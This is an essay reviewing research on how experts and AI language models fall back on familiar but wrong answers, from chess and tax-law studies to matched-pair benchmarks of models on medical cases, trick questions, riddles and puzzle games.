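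Experts can easily avoid a bad default response only if they can see that it is bad. In one problem from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move loses by force. Only 13% of candidate masters found the best move, their lowest score on any problem. The 2013 result also rests on few positions. Only one had a good familiar move, and everyone saw it before the three positions where the familiar move was a blunder.

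### Bridge players and tax advisers under new rules

Other experiments change the rules that experts are used to. The psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players play against a computer with altered rules. Bilalić and colleagues report that changes to the deep structure of the game impaired experts more than novices, while changes to how it looked impaired novices more. This makes sense if experts' habits are mostly about strategy. New symbols for the suits would leave a good player's strategy intact, but a new bidding procedure, the change mentioned in Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998), could make that strategy useless.

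Later summaries often leave out this difference. In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov (2021) writes that experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change, citing *On Being an Expert*, a 1992 chapter by Sternberg and Frensch. Kilov also doesn't mention that the experts still beat the novices at the altered game. Suppose a new rule cuts an expert's score from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 50 to 45. The expert, who had more skill to lose, has lost four times as many points but is still the better player.

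The best-known study of a professional rule change is *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991). It compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Participants read a decided tax case and then worked on a new problem, and the researchers measured how well they applied what they had learned from the case. According to Wiley, the new information concerned a law that disqualified certain standard business deductions.

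In the first of three experiments by Marchant and colleagues, experts and students carried over a little of what they had read, to the same extent. In the other two, the researchers tried to help participants by getting them to think about the case in a more useful way or by giving them several cases. This helped the students but made the experts do worse, which the researchers had not expected. When they looked more closely, they found that the more experienced practitioners accounted for the decline. These practitioners had a rule they applied almost automatically, and the help seems to have brought it to mind. The less experienced practitioners benefited, as the researchers had predicted.

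The old rule interfered with the reasoning of only some experts, and only in the experiments with extra help, so the study doesn't show that tax experts are generally worse than students at learning a new rule. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) instead summarizes it as showing that new rules interfered with experts' reasoning while students learned quickly. The study's researchers worked out their explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

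The most experienced tax practitioners were the most affected by habit, whereas the strongest chess players were the least. This may be because the tax study compared people by experience and the chess studies compared them by results. Someone can apply the same deductions for 20 years without getting better at spotting exceptions, but a chess player who keeps falling for familiar moves will lose games and rating points.

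A theory by the management researcher Erik Dane might also explain both results. As Trinh describes it, practice makes experts' knowledge more detailed and interconnected, but also harder to change. Dane calls this cognitive entrenchment and suggests that experts can avoid it by working in a changing environment or spending time on tasks outside their field. Chess players face new positions in every game, whereas much tax work may be repetitive. But according to Trinh, nobody had tested either remedy by 2019.

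### Kilov's case that expertise is brittle

The philosopher Kilov argues from evidence like this that expertise in general is brittle. He compares experts to software that seems reliable but fails on unusual data or after a small change in its environment. He says experts often can't transfer their skill to similar fields and often adapt poorly to changes within their own field, where novices sometimes outperform them. He allows that brittleness comes in degrees and that some skills, such as reading, transfer widely.

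His evidence for poor transfer comes from several fields. Experienced surgeons had no advantage on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery, where only practice on that simulator helped. Air traffic controllers were no better than other people at keeping track of shapes and colors. Skilled players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling blocks together, were better than less skilled players at mentally rotating Tetris shapes but not other shapes. Professional baseball hitters failed to hit pitches from the Olympic softball player Jennie Finch, although her pitches were slower than the ones they were used to.

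These findings show that skill is narrow, not that it is brittle in the sense of dropping sharply on atypical cases. A surgeon could do badly on a simulator and still notice every unusual feature of a real patient. Bilalić and colleagues made a similar objection before Kilov wrote, arguing that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which bridge experts are not experts. They say the same about two other well-known studies. In one, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, but a more controlled replication found the opposite. In the other, Wiley asked people to find a word that goes with three given words, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse when baseball suggested a wrong answer. For "plate," "broken" and "shot," a fan may get stuck on "home" and miss "glass." But knowing baseball doesn't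 make anyone an expert at word puzzles.

Kilov partly accepts this objection. He defines a field by the situations that matter for realistic performance, and admits that arbitrary rule changes fall outside it. He is still right to find it surprising that novices adapted more easily, but that result is weak evidence of how often experts fail at their actual work. The objection is weaker for the tax study, because tax law changes often and keeping up with it is part of a tax adviser's job.

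The chess experiments are better evidence for Kilov, since chess experts are good at finding the best move. However, he describes them as if the players missed the better solution because they had first solved a run of smothered-mate problems. Saariluoma gave players such problems first, but Bilalić and colleagues relied on the habits players already had, which makes their result more relevant to everyday expertise. Kilov also leaves out that the strongest players were the least affected.

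There are signs of the same pattern outside chess. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which experienced bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context the researchers gave. One senior expert got it right. Bilalić and colleagues also note that skilled typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of an error, and that expert table tennis players adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. One firefighter is very little evidence, and correcting a stroke is much easier than giving up a diagnosis. Still, these examples suggest that practiced skills are not always rigid.

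The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Kilov's. Many experts miss a better answer in their own field when a familiar one looks good enough, and their performance can drop a lot when they do. How common such failures are in real work is unknown, because the researchers chose the problems to produce them.

Kilov also suggests that people with narrow skills can be so successful because they turn atypical cases into typical ones before having to deal with them. The official judo curriculum lists 68 throws, but a study of 39 world and Olympic champions found that they used six on average in competition. He argues that they steer each match toward situations in which those throws work. Experts can do this only if they have some control over the problems they face, and a judo champion has more control than a doctor in an emergency room.

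## Tests that alter familiar problems for AI models

The chess researchers could move one bishop to separate players who were unable to find a short checkmate from players who missed it because a familiar one distracted them. Researchers test language models similarly, by changing a detail in a problem and comparing the answers to both versions. The most informative tests use matched pairs of nearly identical problems, with a control case where the default response is right and a trap case where it is wrong.

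### Scoring matched pairs

The two drowsy patients on anticoagulants form such a pair. A model that orders a head scan for both has handled the control correctly, so its mistake on the patient with no brain can't come from an inability to read case descriptions or from total ignorance of anticoagulants. The kind of mistake also helps identify the cause, because a model that lacks knowledge should make various mistakes on trap cases, while one that misapplies a default response should repeat the control's answer.

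Suppose a model attempts 200 pairs and solves 180 of the controls. On the 180 matching traps, it gets 117 right, repeats the control's answer on 54 and makes a different mistake on 9.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | Solved controls as a share of all pairs | 180/200 = 90% |
| Robust accuracy | Pairs with both answers right as a share of all pairs | 117/200 = 58.5% |
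| Trap rate | Repeats of the control's answer as a share of solved controls | 54/180 = 30% |

The other mistakes make up 9/180, or 5%, of the solved controls. The measures fit together like this:

robust accuracy = baseline accuracy × (1 − trap rate − rate of other mistakes)

Robust accuracy here is 0.9 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.585. If the model had repeated the control's answer 9 times and made 54 other mistakes, its baseline and robust accuracy would be the same, but its trap rate would be only 5%. The traps would then seem hard or confusing for the model, with little sign of a default response.

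A model that doesn't understand the decisive cue would also repeat the control's answer, so researchers need to check separately whether the model understands the cue. The trap rate is also less informative when a question has only two possible answers, because every mistake on a trap then repeats the control's answer. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would have a baseline accuracy of 50%, a robust accuracy of 25% and a trap rate of 50%.

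### Misleading diagnoses

*MedEinst* is the largest set of medical pairs, with 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. It started with 226,814 cases from DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis, and kept those in which the probabilities of the correct disease and its closest competitor differed by less than 0.5%. Language models then turned each list of findings into a patient's first-person account, picked out the phrase that best supported the correct disease over the competitor, and replaced it with a finding typical of the competitor.

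In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the right diagnosis is another one. In the trap case, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the right diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The tested model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

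Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged every pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two models accepted its new diagnosis. Four experienced physicians then checked a random sample of 1,500 pairs against seven criteria, including whether both cases were plausible, the diagnoses appropriate and the edit minimal. They found that 96.1% of these pairs met all seven, and the researchers revised or removed the rest.

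The researchers tested 17 existing systems and one of their own, ECR-Agent. The table shows a selection. The last three columns break down each system's results on the traps whose controls it had solved. The shares of right answers and other mistakes were calculated from the published figures.

| System | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trap right | Control's answer repeated (trap rate) | Other mistake |
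|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| ECR-Agent | 69.5% | 24.2% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

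*MedEinst* concludes that stronger models have stronger expectations, which make them more likely to overlook contrary evidence. The table gives only limited support for this. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they solved the same share of traps, and Claude made more mistakes of other kinds. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has a lower trap rate than either but also solved fewer traps. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the conclusion better, since it did well on the controls but badly on the traps.

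The low baseline accuracy is a bigger problem. The researchers describe the controls as typical presentations, but they selected cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely. If a model narrowed each case down to those two and guessed, its trap rate would be 50%, close to GPT-5's. GPT-5 wasn't only guessing, since it repeated the old diagnosis much more often than it gave the new one. Still, a model may get a near-tie right because it already tends to choose that disease, and it would then tend to choose the same disease on the trap.

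Some traps may also be less clear than their controls. The judges had to decide whether the evidence made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely", not whether it was more likely than the old one. A doctor would probably want to check the young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs for both conditions. The physicians' review makes badly flawed pairs unlikely, but accepting a proposed diagnosis is easier than choosing it over a rival, and no physicians diagnosed the cases unaided.

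GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the test items and were also tested on them. This overlap probably doesn't explain their high trap rates, since models should do better on cases whose answers they have endorsed. But the judges could have mistakenly approved traps for which the old diagnosis was still the better answer.

GPT-5 also classified the errors, and human experts checked some of its classifications. In about 35% of its own errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive cue in its written reasoning. In 43% it mentioned the cue but didn't analyze it enough, and in the remaining 22% it explained the cue away, sometimes with an invented mechanism.

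All the existing systems were told to reason step by step, so that instruction alone wasn't enough. ECR-Agent gives Qwen3-32B a more structured way to reason, in which it looks up evidence that would distinguish the candidate diseases and treats missing signs as evidence against them. This raised baseline accuracy by 29 points, but raised the share of these traps it got right by only about 5. The agent also learned from 853 cases from the same dataset, which could account for part of the improvement.

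### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should you walk or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times on behalf of Opper, a company that provides access to many models. Five models said "drive" every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 did only some of the time. Models that recommended walking usually said it was efficient over such a short distance.

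Models that say "walk" usually seem to have the relevant knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the plain question wrong in all 20 trials. When told to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Details about the car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%.

Other researchers have written many questions of this kind. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. In one category, the task requires an object to be at the destination, as when someone asks whether to walk or sail to a dock to have their boat repaired. Eight models averaged 40% on these questions, tied for the lowest average of any category. GPT-4o got none right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. Across the whole test, GPT-4o scored 39.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and Claude Opus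 4.6 with reasoning on scored 80.3%.

Reasoning mode raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points each. Tang reports that it helped in some categories and hurt in others, and suggests that reasoning can lead a model to abandon a right answer. But each category has only 15 responses per model. On the car-wash type, reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4's score by 13 points, or two responses, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by about 7, or one response. Every model failed three of the questions on every run. The models may share a weakness, or people may also disagree with the official answers. Tang had no human scores to help decide between these explanations.

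In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They surrounded the flaw with numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%. These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected items that a strong model had failed. A model also failed if it noticed the flaw but went along with the request, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on 13.5% of the items. When the researchers removed the misleading task from failures of this kind, the models could often supply the relevant fact.

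### Why traps need controls

Neither set of questions has matched controls, so a model could do well on them by always choosing the more cautious answer. For example, a model that says "drive" may have realized that the car must be at the car wash, or it may say "drive" to every such question. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would distinguish between these explanations.

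*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 matched pairs of questions. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp reverses the right answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry. The versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words, and at least four of five people had to agree on the answer to each version. The trap cases are therefore unlikely to be less clear than the others or formatted differently.

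All ten models made more mistakes on the controls than on the traps. Claude Opus 4.6 got essentially every trap right but gave the cautious answer on 18% of the controls, where it wasn't needed. GPT-5.4 got 92% of the traps and 69% of the controls right. These models were like the chess specialists who rejected a good pawn advance because they had learned an exception to it. Li and colleagues score each model's selectivity, which is the rate of cautious answers on traps minus the rate on controls. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always says "drive". GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88.

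The models still made the car-wash mistake. On traps where an object had to be at the destination, they averaged 73% correct, with GPT-5.4 at only 47%. They averaged at least 92% on other kinds of trap. All the models ran at their default reasoning settings.

The researchers also measured how distance affects the answers of seven models whose internal numbers are public. They made each model answer immediately, with no written working, and calculated

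s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

where d is the distance and P is the probability the model gives to each answer. A positive score favors walking. A model that fully understood the problem would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the scores for the car wash followed nearly the same curve as the scores for a coffee shop, shifted down by a roughly constant amount:

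s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for the coffee shop − a constant

Six of the seven models favored walking to a car wash 100 meters away, and switched to driving at distances that ranged from 200 meters to 3 kilometers, depending on the model. The need to bring the car affected their answers, but a short distance could outweigh it. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually answered correctly because it had little preference for walking, even to the coffee shop when it was 10 meters away. The models answered without reasoning first, so these results may not apply to models that do.

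Prompts that seem to fix the problem also need controls. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, including one that told the model to list the conditions for achieving its goal. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by about 0.04. A fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, increased DeepSeek-R1's needless caution by 31 percentage points and hardly changed its score on the traps. Jo's instructions may work better, but Jo tested them only on the trap version of the question.

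Newer models do better on trick questions in general. On SimpleBench, which has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025. Doroshenko lists a score of 81.9% for Claude Fable in June 2026. Tabbit, a third-party site, lists 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, both slightly above the average of the nine people in the human baseline. Some of this improvement could come from models learning to expect a trick, and detecting that would require matched controls.

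### Disguised and reversed probability puzzles

Probability puzzles are useful for testing default responses because many have a tempting wrong answer and a provable right one. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave models 50 standard textbook exercises and 20 counterintuitive problems. They tested eight pairs of models, each with reasoning mode on and off, and asked every question four times. The models averaged 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode on, scored 84% on the counterintuitive problems.

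The standard and counterintuitive sets in this comparison contain different exercises, so the counterintuitive ones could simply be harder. Reasoning mode made little difference on the standard exercises but generally helped on the counterintuitive ones. This may be because working through a problem helps models resist a tempting answer, or because the counterintuitive problems need more steps.

In a closer comparison, the researchers disguised well-known puzzles by changing the story and keeping the mathematics. Models solved most of the originals almost perfectly, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Models with reasoning mode off scored worst. As with the reworded MMLU questions, the drop suggests memorization, but the new wording may also be harder to read. Some stronger models, however, recognized the original despite the disguise, so the drop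 may understate how much they rely on memory.

One puzzle alters the Monty Hall problem so that the correct answer is reversed. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant chooses a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three.

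In the new version, two of the doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because its owner will pay a fortune to get it back. The host doesn't know that this "golden sheep" is special. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens one of the others at random from those that hide a sheep. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. What the contestant should do next depends on how likely this was for each first choice:

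| First choice | Chance of choosing it | Chance the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3, and the contestant should not switch. Several models gave the answer "switch", which is correct for the original puzzle. Answering that switching makes no difference would also have been wrong, so this mistake suggests that the models were reproducing the famous solution. But this is only one puzzle, it is longer than the original, and it takes an extra step to see why it matters which sheep the host reveals.

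Avena and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to the problems. Scores fell by 11% relative to the earlier results when the suggestion was only a wrong answer, by 7% when the same answer came with an argument the researchers had invented, and by 34% when a wrong answer came with an argument another model had written. Reasoning mode did not clearly reduce these drops. A model may therefore resist a problem's misleading features and still accept somebody else's bad argument about it.

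### Changes that leave the facts alone

Much of the earlier research changed details that shouldn't affect how to solve a problem. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic (2024), a variation on a school mathematics benchmark. According to a summary in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models' scores fell when researchers changed names and numbers or added clauses. Those scores are outdated because they describe models from 2024 or earlier. On the standard probability exercises, nine of the 16 configurations that Avena and colleagues tested in 2026 scored above 99%.

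Cai and colleagues made similar changes to 512 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When they added ten irrelevant sentences to each case, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. To test whether the extra length caused the drop, they replaced the added sentences with blank space. Accuracy returned to 39.0%, so the cause must have been the content of the sentences. The accuracy of larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, fell only slightly. The researchers instructed all the models to reason step by step.

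Removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question has a larger effect. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, again with instructions to reason step by step.

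| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

A model that truly reasons could still score lower when the right answer is missing from the list, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it would score the same on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed. When the right answer is listed, the model only has to rank it above the others, but when it is missing, the model has to rule out every remaining option. That is harder if the question asks for the best next step and another option is almost as good. The study also didn't test whether the phrase "None of the other answers" itself lowers scores, which it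 could have done by adding the phrase as an extra, wrong option.

Flaws in the original questions could make this worse. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) traced 41% of o1's initial errors on MedQA to problems with the questions, such as missing figures or ambiguous wording. The clinician's check should have caught some of these problems. The patient's symptoms in the modified questions still point to the right treatment, so these are not atypical cases. The results are better evidence that models relied on the list of options than that they would misdiagnose an unusual patient.

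The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. Newer models show a similar weakness on mathematics questions. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 97.5% on 1,118 questions in their original form, but when no option was valid, it chose one 14.4% of the time. The older GPT-4.1-mini scored 95.3% on the original questions and chose an option 31.0% of the time when none was valid. Both models had been told in the instructions that there might be no valid option and that they would lose a point for choosing an invalid one, so a lack of warning is unlikely to explain these errors.

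## People and models given the same problems

The chess players and the language models worked on different problems, so those experiments can't show whether people and models find the same cases hard. Some researchers have since given both the same test. The results depend a good deal on which people took it and on how much of their working the models could write out and keep.

### Riddles with the trick removed

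In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday. The solver has to explain how. The traditional answer is that Friday is the horse's name. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce 30 matched pairs. The researchers collected riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times, adding one sentence of explanation. The researchers also recruited 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

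| Who answered | Original riddles right | Altered riddles right | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

The models and the people had similar scores across both kinds of question, 67.9% and 65.8%, but opposite default responses. Most of the models looked for a trick in anything shaped like a riddle, and this caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles. People tended to take the words literally, which accounted for 57.6% of their errors on the originals. The atypical cases were therefore the altered riddles for the models and the originals for the people.

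The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but they loosened the scoring for both people and models after finding that some riddles had other valid answers. For example, someone could say that the horse is named after the day the cowboy arrived, even if he leaves on a different day. Under the stricter scoring, people got only 36.7% of the original riddles right, and the models still did much worse on the altered riddles than on the originals.

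The last column of the table comes from a check on memorization, in which the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could do this for a well-known riddle about an echo, but none could for some of the others. When a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. For a model with an even chance on both, that would mean moving to about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

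This looks like the Einstellung effect, in which a remembered answer blocks a simpler one. But the evidence is only correlational, and famous riddles may be the ones that most obviously look like riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered versions right, so recalling the original doesn't make the mistake inevitable.

No model in this study used a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for only a sentence of explanation. The models might have noticed that the altered riddles were straightforward if they had worked through them before answering.

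The people also weren't riddle experts. The researchers threw out eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but they kept the riddles that models had memorized. On the original riddles, they were comparing models that had often seen the solution with people who had to work it out. The people had no remembered solution to distract them on the altered riddles. The comparison therefore can't show that people are more flexible than models with the same amount of practice.

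People may also have had a hint that the models lacked. Each person saw both kinds of riddle mixed together, so after a plain one they could work out that not every question had a trick. The models saw each question by itself.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since nearly every question of this form on the internet has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given had one. This seems to describe the errors correctly, but it doesn't show how much the habit of expecting tricks matters outside riddles, where few questions are phrased this way.

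### Medical questions with a blocking fact

The people in the best-known medical comparison did have relevant training. Kim and colleagues call their 100 medical questions mARC, short for medical abstraction and reasoning corpus. Shidara and colleagues later wrote out the logic of the question about the drowsy patient with no brain. They call the anticoagulant the "cue", which triggers the default rule (suspect a brain bleed), and the anencephaly the "blocker":

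brain bleed → the patient has a brain

anencephaly → the patient has no brain

therefore, anencephaly → no brain bleed

The default rule has exceptions, but the conclusion in the last line is always true if the first two lines are. A doctor who accepts the first two lines and still orders the scan has reasoned incorrectly, regardless of the patient's other conditions.

Another question has a less clear-cut answer. A man who has lived his whole life on a space station appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and a blood pressure of 75/59, compared with about 90/60 normally. GPT-4o's answer was to give him norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, while the official answer is to try waking him up. The official answer is sensible, but the question doesn't rule out shock, so the answer depends on judging that waking someone is quick and should come first.

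In the first study, which used models available in December 2024, most models got fewer than half the questions right. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. Several models scored around or below the 20% expected from guessing. Even the best models gave the same answer on repeated runs much more often than they gave the right one. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models were inflexible and urged caution about using them in clinics.

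Shidara and colleagues, including several researchers from the earlier study, repeated the test with newer models and published the results in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 75%. Its score and those of three other reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast) did not differ significantly from the physicians' score. About a year earlier, the models tested had done clearly worse than physicians.

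Some of the improvement might not be due to better reasoning. Kim and colleagues had put the questions online, so newer models could have seen them in training. Models without a reasoning mode still did poorly, which is evidence against this, although many of those models were also older. Also, 53 of the questions offer the option of gathering more information, so a newer model might do better just because it is more cautious. mARC has no control cases that would reveal this.

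### Five physicians

The human data in this comparison are weaker. Both papers report an average score of 66% from five physicians recruited in the same way, apparently the same five. They worked in pediatrics, internal medicine and neurology, though the questions also cover fields such as neurosurgery, eye disease and obstetrics. They had two hours for 100 questions, an average of 72 seconds per question.

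Shidara and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 75% for the physicians' average, but even that may be too narrow. Kim and colleagues report a standard error of 5.3 points. With only five people, the usual formula multiplies this by about 2.8, which gives a range of roughly 51% to 81%. The model's interval of 74% to 76% is much narrower, but it seems to reflect only how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. The model's score could easily differ by several points on another 100 questions of the same kind.

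Shidara and colleagues then looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these and 73% on the rest. The researchers counted a model as confidently correct on a question if it was right in enough of 15 runs (in practice, at least 11) to rule out, with reasonable confidence, that it was right only half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 was confidently correct on 11 of the 20 questions, confidently wrong on five and in between on four. The five best models were each confidently correct on 11 to 14 of the 20.

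The researchers take this as evidence that strong reasoning models can avoid traps that catch people, but it is weaker than it looks because they chose questions on which the physicians had done badly. With five physicians and 20 questions, a score of 36% means 36 right answers out of 100. At most two physicians could have answered any question in the set correctly, so at least 16 of the 20 questions must have had exactly two right answers. Any of those 16 would have been excluded if one more physician had answered it correctly. A fair test would use one group of physicians to pick the hard questions and another to answer them.

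### New games and a vanishing human lead

Riddles and medical questions mislead by looking familiar, while other tests remove anything familiar that a person or model could rely on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of general intelligence, describes a test of this kind made up of 135 simple computer games played on a grid of colored squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out how to win by pressing keys or clicking on squares and seeing what happens.

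The score depends on efficiency. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, because the first level of each game works as a tutorial. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. A model with a total score below 1% must therefore have failed most of the levels, and can't just have been slow.

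When the foundation released the test in March 2026, it said that people could solve every game, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. People's lead was nearly gone by September. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the next record holder, 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. In the standard setup, a model can carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarize long histories.

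| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The adapted scores for November come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard ones from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The columns use different setups, so a difference between their scores can't be attributed to the model alone. Even on the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

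With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people, even after learning to win. The model kept notes on each game's rules, the positions of objects and the order of planned moves, in a compact shorthand it had made up.

Developers might have trained their models on many similar games, which would make the test's games less new to the models. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. On one of them, Gemini 3 used the test's numerical code for colors in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps the scored games private and makes them unlike the public ones. This prevents models from memorizing the scored games, but developers could still train them on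 similar ones.

A perfect score on these games also doesn't show that a model will notice when a familiar answer is wrong, because the games have few familiar answers that could mislead it. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a large human advantage will last, especially when the evidence for it is more than a few months old.

### What reasoning mode changed

These comparisons don't fully support the claim that reasoning mode fixes brittleness. On mARC, every model that matched physicians had a reasoning mode, but so did o1, which had scored 48% a year earlier. Later reasoning models differ from o1 in their training and general ability as well as in how they reason, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The riddle study tested models without reasoning and still found a large gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others, so something other than reasoning can also make a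 large difference.

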